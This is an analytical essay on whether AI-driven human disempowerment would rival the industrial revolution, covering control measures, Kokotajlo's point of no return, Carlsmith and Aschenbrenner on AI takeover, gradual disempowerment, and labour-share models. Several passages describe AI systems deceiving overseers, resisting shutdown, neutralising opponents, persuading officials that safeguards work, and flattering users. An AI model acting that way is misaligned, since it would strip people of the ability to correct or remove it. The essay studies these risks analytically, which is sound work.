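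The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review of AI risks, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which quotes this definition, bases its own classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It adds that even cases where regaining control is impossible vary in severity, up to the complete marginalisation of humanity. A dictator who ruled through obedient AI would not meet the definition, however many people lost power, because the AI would still be under someone's control.

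Loss of control can begin without AI systems resisting people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively give control away. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they might do so because of competitive pressure or because they trust the systems' decisions.

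A scale of warning signs could miss voluntary disempowerment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels from 0 to 5, based on behaviour such as deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. At level 1, researchers have seen such behaviour only in experiments, and at level 5 the means of control have failed and corrections no longer work. If people willingly handed every important decision to well-behaved AI systems, the level could stay at 0.

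### Losing influence and losing the way back

Sienicki and Sienicki come closest to a measure of disempowerment itself. Their October 2026 paper defines it as losing influence and having no realistic way to regain it, and uses a separate quantity for each part.

One measure of disempowerment is how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Another is the probability that people will keep or recover their influence after some hazardous process involving AI. A country under military occupation might score low on current influence but high on this probability if its allies were about to liberate it. A society that still made its own decisions, but was losing the skills and institutions it would need to take them back from AI, might score high on current influence but low on the probability of keeping or recovering it. Measuring only current influence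 would make the occupied country look worse off than this society.

Sienicki and Sienicki do not offer their scale from 0 to 1 as a working measure. It has no calibration or threshold, and it does not specify how influence is shared among people or which decisions they can still challenge. Permanence is also difficult to establish. They point out that failing to recover by a certain date does not prove that recovery is impossible, so researchers would have to explain why no realistic way to recover remained. A claim of practical irreversibility, in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense, is easier to test because it concerns only what people could do at the time.

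### What no measure yet captures

None of these measures accounts for how much each decision matters. Someone who can choose among four breakfast cereals has 2 bits of power, the same as someone who can choose among four constitutions for her country. Researchers could give some choices more weight, but they would first have to agree on the weights.

A measure based on what each person can achieve alone would also miss influence that people have only as a group. One vote almost never decides an election with millions of voters, so the citizens of a healthy democracy would score very low on power over who governs them. If AI systems abolished elections, the citizens' scores would barely change, even though together they would have lost the ability to remove a government.

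People's wishes can also change while their options stay the same. Bales notes that AI systems could shape human beliefs and preferences and so steer civilisation indirectly. He doesn't class this as disenfranchisement, but thinks it raises similar issues. An AI system could persuade the school leaver, and everyone like her, to choose farming while all four options stayed open to her. Her measured power would then remain 0.80, or 2 bits.

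The lack of historical measurements is the most serious problem for a comparison with industrialisation. Turner and colleagues worked with abstract environments, and Heitzig and Potham with small models and a simulated grid. Neither group gives a value for any real society, in 1750 or today. Even if someone could show that AI had cut human power by half, they could not yet say whether the industrial revolution had changed it by more or less.

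## Would a complete loss of human control be enough by itself?

Nobody has measured how much power people gained or lost through industrialisation, so only argument can support the claim that a complete loss of human control would be as large a change. Carlsmith made that claim in his 2021 report, in footnote 17, which is only three sentences long.

### Carlsmith's footnote

The footnote is in a passage where Carlsmith decides which AI systems his forecast should cover. He thinks AI could threaten human power without being "human-level" or superintelligent, and in the footnote he considers the label "transformative AI".

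He begins by granting that AI progress which disempowered all humans would be transformative in Karnofsky's sense. He offers no argument for this.

He then explains that the label would not help him, because such a transformation is the result he is trying to forecast and so can't also be the cause. Similarly, a doctor who wants to know how likely a new virus is to kill a million people has to start with something she can check beforehand, such as how easily it spreads. If she started by assuming a "catastrophic virus", meaning one that kills a million people, she would be assuming the answer. For the same reason, Carlsmith's first premise describes only what AI systems can do, and disempowerment does not appear until the fifth.

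Finally, he says that disempowerment does not require the economy to grow at any particular rate. An army can conquer a country without making it richer. He leaves room for debate about how much an AI that could disempower everyone would be worth to the economy. It would probably be worth a lot, because companies pay for several of the skills he lists as sources of power, such as engineering and business strategy.

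People could plausibly lose power without fast growth. It is harder to show that this would be as large a change as industrialisation, and that depends on what a complete loss of power involves.

### What "complete" means

A complete loss of control would still leave people with many everyday choices. Chimpanzees, Carlsmith's example of a disempowered species, decide where to look for food and which companions to groom, but they have no say in whether a logging company clears their forest.

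A complete loss of human control would mean that no group of people, however large or well organised, could overrule AI systems on any decision that mattered to society's future. The loss would also have to be permanent and affect nearly everyone. Carlsmith's fifth premise refers to approximately all of humanity, so the loss could still be complete if a few remote communities remained independent. It could also be complete if parliaments survived, as long as none of their decisions could bind the AI systems.

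AI systems would not need to control everything for humans to lose control completely. Carlsmith notes that human control over other species has limits. People have never got rid of mice, for example, but mice have no influence over what people build or where. Similarly, humanity could have no influence over civilisation's future even if AI systems failed to find or govern every human.

### A rich, healthy and powerless world

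If people lost all control in this sense but stayed rich and healthy, only one of Muehlhauser's six measures, the share of people living in democracies, would be likely to fall. Someone who judged the change by his charts alone would probably conclude that it was much smaller than industrialisation.

But Karnofsky's definition depends on how broad and deep a change is, not on the charts. A complete loss of control would be as broad as possible, so the dispute is about how deep its effect would be.

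One could argue that a complete loss of human control would be a shallow change, because most people already have almost no influence over civilisation. If AI systems took power tonight and kept a nurse's hospital running, her shift tomorrow might be the same. She would have lost a share of power too small for her to have noticed using it. Her great-great-grandparents probably had even less say in how they were governed.

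However, voters and strikers can change a government when enough of them act together, and a complete loss of control would take away that power. People's comfort would depend on the AI systems' goals, and if those systems began to treat people badly a century later, nobody could correct them.

Many people also value self-government for its own sake. If an empire offered to double a country's income in return for ruling it forever, many citizens would refuse, even if they trusted the empire to keep its promise. For them, influence over their future is part of a good life, alongside health and income.

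A complete loss of human control would also have no precedent in human history. Farming and industry changed which people ruled and what they could do, but humans still made the decisions. Carlsmith describes humans' growing ability to control their environment as a force of unprecedented power, even on the scale of the Earth's history. If other agents took over that control, the change could reasonably rank above industrialisation.

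These are good reasons to count influence over civilisation as a measure in its own right. Losing it completely and permanently would then be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, even if nobody became poorer or died younger. This conclusion depends on a judgement about what matters, so someone who cares only about welfare could consistently reply that losing control merely creates a risk of a transformation, which would happen only if the AI systems later made life much worse.

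### The growth standard

Carlsmith drew on forecasts that Ajeya Cotra made for Open Philanthropy, and her definition of transformative AI avoids this judgement. She defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable (quoted in Kokotajlo, 2020, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*).

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives about 3% a year or less as the standard forecast for world growth, so a tenfold acceleration would mean roughly 30%. The world economy doubles in a little over two and a half years at 30%, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

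The main advantage of this standard is that economists already measure growth. Two people who disagree about whether comfort makes up for lost power could still agree on whether the economy had grown by 30%. Researchers can also compare the figure with long-run records and use it in forecasts. For example, a model that the economist David Roodman fitted to estimates of past world output gave a 50% probability that annual growth would reach 30% by 2043.

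Cotra's standard is also helpful because it is based on how much growth AI would cause if businesses used it wherever that was profitable, so AI can meet the standard before they have finished adopting it. Kokotajlo criticises the standard but considers it much better than waiting for the first year in which world output doubles.

The industrial revolution took a long time to produce a tenfold acceleration. On the Maddison figures, world income per person grew about three times as fast between 1820 and 1850 as it had over the previous eight centuries. From 1850 to 1900 it grew more than twenty times as fast as in those eight centuries. This comparison is rough because Cotra's standard concerns total output rather than income per person.

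The standard's weakness is that it doesn't measure loss of control. If AI systems took power and used it to keep the economy stable, growth would stay the same. Cotra's definition would include those systems only if they could have raised growth tenfold in ordinary commercial use, so it would exclude systems that were good at taking power but too expensive to replace most workers.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

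Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that people could easily lose control before economic growth sped up much. By "control" he meant the chance to prevent a bad outcome. His point of no return is the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which might come years before AI systems openly ruled. He told a commenter that by faster growth he meant a noticeable rise, to perhaps 9% a year or more.

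His main argument was that AI needs one set of abilities to speed up the economy and another to cause a point of no return, and that each set takes time to have its effect. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match. He did not claim to know which would come first, and accepted that growth could speed up years before the point of no return.

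Humans might lose control before AI transforms the economy, partly because of cost. AI has to do many jobs more cheaply than people can to transform the economy, but a single system might be enough to guide a political faction from behind the scenes, even at a million dollars a day. Kokotajlo imagines a government that takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Few businesses would use it, because it would cost 200 times as much as a worker who earns $50 an hour, but it might still be clever enough to persuade officials that its safeguards worked.

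A takeover might also take less time than raising economic output. Companies have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms before output rises, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo adds that an AI system would not need an army if it could neutralise its opponents. In 2020 he described those opponents as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts, and he thought governments might keep ignoring this group.

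The technology might also exist without reaching the economy. Rival superpowers could keep their best systems secret, or regulation could hold back commercial use until AI was powerful enough to get around it. In other scenarios, people use weaker AI to argue successfully against safety measures, or persuasive AI damages public debate so badly that society can't deal with the risk.

#### The colonial precedent

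Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. But world output still seemed to be on its old growth path, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He thinks it was already fairly clear by 1700 that European states and culture would dominate, and that other societies could do little to prevent it.

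The example shows that a great shift in power can come before industrial growth. But it is weaker evidence about growth in general, because the world economy may already have been changing by 1700. Growth of 0.14% a year would multiply a population more than 4,000 times over 6,000 years. No ancient population grew that much, so a society that sustained this rate for centuries before 1700 was already unusual. Kokotajlo later wrote that he takes seriously an objection to the precedent raised by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects growth to speed up first.

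#### Replies and objections

One commenter, Matthew Barnett, strengthened the case by pointing to research on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo. Businesses have to restructure before they benefit from such technologies, and the cost of restructuring can reduce output at first. Growth might therefore slow just as AI became powerful.

Christiano remained unconvinced. He told Kokotajlo that companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier inventions. They could then deploy each generation and speed up growth in the months or years before a much better one arrived. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but did not change his own position.

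The Center on Long-Term Risk published a version of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, in which Kokotajlo also answers several objections. One is that output is concrete and easy to measure. He replies that defining the right thing matters more than defining it precisely. He agrees that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better indicator than world output.

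A harder objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some extra economic growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth might require AI to automate, say, 30% of human tasks, and that the tasks needed for a point of no return could easily be among them. That is possible, but he chose the 30% for illustration and does not show that AI would automate the dangerous tasks early.

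#### The argument in late 2026

AI has since become far more capable, but economic growth has lagged behind, as Kokotajlo predicted. Anyone who took slow growth as proof that AI was still weak would have badly underestimated it. Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026) that the reorganisation of work needed to get the full economic benefit from AI had not really started, even in software engineering.

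Other parts of the argument look weaker. AI companies sell very capable models to the public for far less than $10,000 an hour, although they keep some stronger models to themselves. The opposition is no longer a tiny group, and Narayanan spoke of a political backlash against AI. Disempowerment is therefore less likely to come from a secret, expensive system that disarms a few critics.

Kokotajlo's conclusion also requires people to pass the point of no return during the delay, and nobody has shown that this has happened. The delay could instead give governments time to respond to capable AI before the economy depends on it. The evidence so far supports his criticism of using growth as a warning sign more than his prediction that people will lose control first.

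### Would rival AI systems keep each other in check?

A complete loss of control might never happen if AI systems restrained one another. Leopold Aschenbrenner took this view in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), his review of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. He described human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, he wrote, and Amazon has great power and goals that differ from society's, yet neither has taken over. He expected dangerous AI to appear in a world already full of other advanced systems, which people could use against it.

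Carlsmith replied that rivalry among the powerful does not protect the weak, just as competition among humans does not give chimpanzees any power. He imagined a world of very powerful AI systems, each trying to get as many clicks as possible on a different website. The systems might be evenly matched and hold each other back, but people would have become too weak to compete with any of them, and the world would be organised around clicks.

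To be safe, people would therefore have to remain competitive. Carlsmith saw two ways to do this. They could build advanced AI that did not seek power in unintended ways but was as capable as the systems that did. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, good computer security, control of computing hardware and existing armies. He thought the second approach would be a temporary fix at best if AI kept improving.

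Aschenbrenner thought these advantages would help a great deal. The navy could intercept shipments of computer chips, and missiles could destroy data centres. Carlsmith answered that a system needs much less computing power to run than to train, and that it could buy more, steal it or persuade people to provide it. People might also disagree about whether there was an emergency.

They also disagreed about setting AI systems against each other. Aschenbrenner thought it implausible that American and Chinese military AI, built to fight each other, would all fail in the same way and cooperate to deceive people. Carlsmith did not think they would have to cooperate. If nobody knew how to build trustworthy systems, everyone would be building untrustworthy ones, and a government that wanted its system to win would have a reason to give it more resources and independence.

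Carlsmith is right that competition among AI systems would not be enough to protect people. China, Amazon, and the states, courts and customers that restrain them all consist of people, so humans keep power whoever wins. We can therefore learn little from these examples about a contest in which no human group is among the strongest competitors. Kokotajlo observes that European empires fought each other while they were conquering other societies.

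The comparison with chimpanzees does not show that people would fall behind. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people design AI systems and decide where to use them, as Carlsmith's report acknowledges. People also start out controlling all the armies, factories and data centres. Carlsmith expected complicated bargaining between people and moderately powerful AI systems, which he found reassuring. Rivalry could therefore give people time, but they would have to use it to find a lasting way to stay competitive.

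#### A mild takeover

Aschenbrenner also doubted that losing power would be such a great change. He expected people to fight and defeat obviously hostile AI, so the systems that did take over would probably have goals only slightly different from human ones. For instance, an AI system might try to maximise economic output, a decent proxy for welfare, and neglect opera, much as he thought society already did. He compared the most likely outcome to a victory by a political party one dislikes.

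Carlsmith expected that in most cases people would have wanted to stop the takeover but failed to do so. He also doubted that economic output would remain a good proxy for welfare once a powerful system pursued it to the extreme.

Even if Aschenbrenner were right about the AI system's goals, his comparison leaves out that voters can remove a party they dislike at the next election. If an AI system adopted exactly that party's policies and nobody could ever remove it, people would have lost the power to change course, whatever effects those policies had.

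### A transformation with people in charge

AI could also bring about a change as large as industrialisation without disempowering people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. They describe a world in which people and organisations hold most of the control, and controlling AI makes up a growing share of people's work.

They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful applications and getting people to adopt them, and they expect each to happen at its own pace. Narayanan uses electricity as an example of slow adoption. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators and changing nothing else, which did not work. It took about forty years to discover that electric power could go wherever a factory needed it, and to rearrange buildings, training and labour law around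 assembly lines.

Narayanan nevertheless calls AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. He compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. If he is right, a transformation of this size does not require human disempowerment, though disempowerment may be enough for one.

The comparison with a crane has a serious problem, because a crane does not decide where to put its load. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* points out that human brains took on a larger role when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what role brains will have once machines replace them too. People might keep control in name only, as a chief executive would if she approved all of an AI system's recommendations because she could no longer judge them.

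Narayanan warns that treating AI agents as black boxes could lead people to give up control gradually. He also warns against people relying on AI for tasks they have not mastered themselves. He expects that keeping control will take policy, politics and a lot of hard work.

Narayanan also agrees with Carlsmith that a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, whether or not the AI had good goals. He expects people to avoid that future, but he would consider it a disaster even if incomes and life expectancy did not fall.

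#### How long the normal period might last

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with their main opponents, Kokotajlo and the other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. Both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", meaning systems that could learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that nothing would be normal if companies built and deployed such systems within a decade, and that current AI should not have independent control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

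Some of the essay's forecasts have already failed. Both groups expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative insights of human science. By the end of November, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in some cases with little or no human help.

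Those results do not refute the claim that adoption is slow, since a proof does not change how a hospital or factory is run. The greater threat to the idea of AI as a normal technology is that AI might take over its own development. Narayanan says his framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, perhaps caused by AI that improves itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, ending in models so capable that today's limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 essay that draws on two case studies. The "yet" in the title leaves open whether agents will later be able to do such research, and two case studies are weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in a few years.

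### Growth and control together

Fast growth and a loss of control may both come from AI that can plan and act strategically. Aschenbrenner found it quite plausible that only such AI could drive explosive growth, because systems that merely answer questions might still need human workers alongside them. If so, AI that met Cotra's standard might also seek power. People could then keep control during explosive growth only if they could restrain such systems or make them trustworthy.

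The table gives one scenario for each combination. In the scenario with the very expensive AI, growth would eventually speed up as costs fall, unless the AI systems in charge had no interest in raising it. Cotra's standard would count only the two scenarios with tenfold growth, but all four could be transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

| | People keep control | People lose control completely |
|---|---|---|
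| **Growth speeds up tenfold or more** | Strategic AI systems drive explosive growth, while people use rival systems and their own armies to keep them in check, as Aschenbrenner expected. | AI neutralises its opponents before the economy changes. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year, in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios. |
| **Growth does not speed up tenfold** | AI spreads through the economy over several decades, and people work mainly as its operators, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. | An AI system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to replace most workers, in another of Kokotajlo's scenarios. |

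## How much loss of control over the economy would be enough?

People could lose far less than all of their control, and they could lose it in the economy first. Their economic power comes from earning income from work, owning assets such as houses and shares, and deciding what the economy produces. Each of these could decline without the others declining.

Suppose every citizen of a small country owned shares in its automated companies and helped elect their directors. Nobody would earn a wage, but the citizens could still choose whether the economy produced hospitals or yachts.

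Suppose AI-run funds bought up a town's factories, shops and houses but kept employing the residents at good wages. The residents would own almost nothing, but they would still have some say over production because the funds would need them as workers and customers.

The power to decide is the easiest to lose without noticing. A teacher may have a good salary and a pension invested in a thousand companies without influencing what any of them makes. If AI systems took over the management of all these companies, and no shareholder could follow their reasoning, her salary and pension might stay the same.

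AI might also move decisions away from markets altogether. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe research suggesting that AI could collect and use the scattered local knowledge that once gave markets their advantage over central planners. Planning might then become more efficient than markets for the first time, and much would depend on who controlled the planning system.

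### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose economic power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but also because none of these systems can run without human work and judgement. They think this dependence matters more than voting or striking, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

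In their example, a customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all want to earn money, and she can pay for it because someone wants her work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payments for labour have made up about 60% for over a century. If AI did all this work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to supply what workers want.

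Each step towards relying on AI could make sense to whoever took it. A company that insists on human approval for every investment may lose to a rival that lets AI decide faster. Software is also easy to copy, while a specialist needs years of training. Employers must follow labour laws and pay payroll taxes for people but not for software. If students expect AI to take over accountancy, fewer will study it, and companies will then depend on AI even more.

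Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, a belief that badly harmed the people who held it tended to die out when their community failed. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful belief could flourish without a healthy human community to sustain it. Governments would also need their citizens' work and taxes less. Losing control in one area could stop people from regaining it in another, since companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the profits on lobbying and changing public opinion.

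*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but direct an ever smaller fraction of the economy. Growth might look excellent even if almost all of it went into computing for purposes that no human had chosen. Kulveit and his co-authors compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more art and reach more people than ever but have little influence in the countries around them.

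### Objections to the gradual story

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out an obvious gap in the economic argument. When human wages disappear, people still own the capital, and AI systems can invest it for them. If the systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Some people would become extremely rich, but humanity as a whole would not have lost its economic power.

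The same critic asks how the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control if they had truthful AI advisers. These leaders would know what was coming, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by AI that didn't reliably do what its users wanted are each about ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI that did.

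This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but the critic accepts that markets and competition could disempower the majority even if no elite set out to do so. Everyone might lose power even if AI systems were only slightly unreliable and never openly hostile. For example, companies might compete to sell assistants that flattered their users, and people who insisted on truthful ones might become a shrinking minority.

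*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that even thoughtful people tend to avoid engaging with the core argument. That may be true of many readers, but it does not answer the objections of those who did engage with it.

A slow process should also give people time to respond, possibly with AI's help, but they could use that time only if they kept the ability to act. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which people delegate more to AI because they are less efficient than it is, lose their own skills as a result, and find it increasingly hard to resist. It also objects that Kulveit and his co-authors assume today's institutions serve people well enough for complaints and votes to correct their mistakes. If institutions don't, people have less control to lose but are also in a worse position to defend it.

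Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. Expectations can change events, as when a rumour that a bank is failing causes a run that ruins it. He therefore thinks the prospect of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval before such AI exists.

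Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility, but resistance can fail or backfire. If a union won a large pay rise, for instance, its employer would have a stronger reason to automate.

### What economic models imply

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy on its way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into tiny tasks that take a machine different amounts of computing. As computers improve, machines can do tasks that need more computing, and only people can do the rest.

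Production requires every kind of task, so cheap machine work at first makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, and wages rise. Later, too many workers compete for too few tasks, and wages fall. Investment pushes wages back up, because a larger stock of machines makes human work scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether automation or investment is faster.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
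|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year, about 1% of the tasks still left to people | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very quickly, but a long tail stays human | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

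Output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual, and by 18% once machines can do everything. The 18% follows directly from the numbers that Korinek and Suh put in:

growth = (A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 0.18

Here A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year, ρ is how impatient people are to consume, δ is the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. The model shows that full automation could make growth much faster, but 18% is not a forecast, since growth would be only 8% if A were 0.3. Even 18% would fall slightly short of a tenfold acceleration from 2%, so an economy could automate everything without meeting the growth standard.

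Korinek and Suh's starting values imply a wage of about 1.40 units, and full automation lowers it by 64%, to 0.50.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more comfortable conclusion. He calls work "bottleneck" if growth requires it and "supplementary" otherwise. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. A worker then earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace her.

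Computing power keeps growing in this model and wages do not, so the labour share falls towards zero. If AI can do all work, the share is simply:

labour share = human computing ÷ (human computing + machine computing)

For the share to fall to 10%, machines would need nine times as much computing power as people. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for one brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. With eight billion people, machine computing would have to grow by a factor of about 700,000 to 70 million. This assumes that AI needs as much computing as a brain to do the same work, which could easily be wrong by a large factor.

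Yet Restrepo shows that total wages would never be lower than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much.

The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about what workers need in order to produce. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computers and no other scarce resource, so the people in the zone need only each other's labor. Korinek and Suh's workers already use machines, and full automation roughly triples the cost of renting one. By their figures, each worker who tried to carry on as before would owe about 2.3 units in rent but produce about 2.1, so wages fall to exactly what people would earn without machines.

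Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production depends on other finite resources, though he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. Korinek and Suh find that a fixed resource, such as minerals, eventually drives wages down even if humans always do some tasks, but automated research can raise wages in their model. So the models do not show that full automation must make workers poorer. Wages would not fall if workers could still get tools, land and energy at close to the old prices.

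#### Would people still pay for human work?

The labour share might stay high if people wanted some things precisely because a human made them, such as a concert. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a person's satisfaction is:

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

Suppose machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work, but people tire of them as they become plentiful. If the amount of human work stays at 1 unit while the amount of machine-made goods rises from 1 unit to 5 and then to 10, the share of spending that goes to human work rises from 9% to 52% and then to 99%.

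The essay nevertheless concludes that the labour share will probably fall towards zero. Beaches and other natural resources will stay scarce too, and people may never have enough of some things that machines provide, such as extra years of life. Lawsuits and wars could use unlimited machine work because each side wants to outdo the other. Human performances also take time, and few people would spend an evening at a play if something far better were available. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for only 1.1% of US output, so demand for them would have to grow enormously to replace most wages.

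### Keeping pay while losing weight in the economy

A falling labour share doesn't have to reduce anyone's pay. Suppose output is 100 and the labour share is 55%, so workers receive 55. If the share falls to 10%, they still receive 55 as long as output rises to 550. That takes about 69 years at 2.5% annual growth, 10 years at 18%, and 6.5 years at 30%.

Over the same period, all other income rises from 45 to 495, so workers go from having more income than everyone else combined to having a ninth as much. They could still afford food and clothes if AI made these cheaply, but they would be bidding for land and housing against people or companies whose income had grown elevenfold. This is how relative disempowerment could become absolute.

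Workers would also lose influence over what businesses make, though few would see the loss in their pay. A boycott by every worker in the country might once have ruined a company, but by then it would affect only a small part of total spending, and strikes would matter less too.

### Does owning capital preserve control?

Workers who also owned shares would receive some of the income that didn't go to wages, so ownership might protect people after their work had lost its value. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts this because of what happened to landowners during the industrial revolution. Before it, a small landed class owned most of the capital in almost every society and usually ran the government too. Within one or two centuries landowners had become a minor force, in many countries without any violence, even though industry needed huge investments and they had seemed well placed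 to profit from it.

Millidge thinks that landowners declined partly because wealth took a new form. Factories and railways could earn much more than farmland, and some industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits until they were richer than the old landed families. Landowners could in theory have bought a share of every new business, but most growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily invest in, as with start-ups today. Landowners also understood farming better than manufacturing, so they didn't know how much a site was worth to a factory owner and couldn't charge accordingly.

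Even small losses add up. If newcomers gain 1% of the original owners' share each time the economy renews itself, the owners lose half their share after about 69 renewals. If newcomers gain half each time, the owners have about 6% of their original share left after four. Millidge expects AI systems to be the newcomers, building up their own capital in a fast-growing economy. He also expects most people to live better than they do now while this happens.

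Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect nearly the opposite. They argue that once capital can fully replace labour, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the change, or to their heirs, and especially to those who save the most. New fortunes broke up old ones in the past because investors could not own the entrepreneurs, but investors could own an AI that does the entrepreneur's work.

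The best reply to the comparison with landowners is that the industrialists who displaced them could own property in their own names, whereas AI systems can't unless people let them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds no competitive pressure to allow it. A business owner can let AI run everything without supervision and still keep the profits.

But Millidge also argues that people could pass the point of no return while they still owned everything on paper. Shareholders already have limited control over managers, who know far more about the business. AI managers might also be faster and cleverer than their shareholders, and work in industries that few people understand. Ownership therefore protects people's income better than their power to make decisions. To keep both, owners would need truthful reports from AI systems and a realistic way to replace those systems.

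Ownership would also protect only a minority. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to 1, if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.75 for wealth in the United States and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Many people's main asset is a house, which contributes nothing to making robots or computers.

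If nearly all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95, compared with a record of 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. They see a global, highly progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, are less certain that capital would receive nearly all income. In their model, nearly full automation sends all income to capital owners only under a particular condition. If that happens, they favour a tax-funded basic income.

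### What would count as industrial scale?

In the NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes the industrial revolution as a change in what was scarce. Before then, land limited production and human labour was not worth much. Machines and new technology made labour the scarce input, and living standards in advanced economies have since risen about twentyfold. AI that could replace labour would end this scarcity and so reverse one of the main economic effects of industrialisation.

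One test of whether labour is still scarce is what would happen if half of all workers stopped working. Restrepo writes that today's economy would collapse, but that an economy with AGI would hardly be affected. In the starting economy of Korinek and Suh's model, output would fall by about 40%. In Restrepo's fully automated economy, it would fall by only 5% if the labour share were 10%. A 5% fall would be painful, but owners and governments could probably wait for the strike to end.

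A labour share of about 10% across the world economy is therefore a reasonable sign that workers have lost power on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. The exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, and 5% or 15% would be about as easy to defend.

A low labour share would not be enough by itself, because citizens might still own the machines or direct them through taxes and laws. People would also have to lose any other effective say over what the economy produced, and have no practical way to get it back. If a few owners and officials could still overrule the AI systems, most people would have lost control of the economy, but humanity as a whole would not have.

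People could also lose the power to make economic decisions before they lose their income. If AI systems chose nearly all investments and nobody could overrule them, the loss of control would be comparable in scale to the industrial revolution even if the labour share were still 40%, because wages would depend on choices that no human could change.

#### The economy in late 2026

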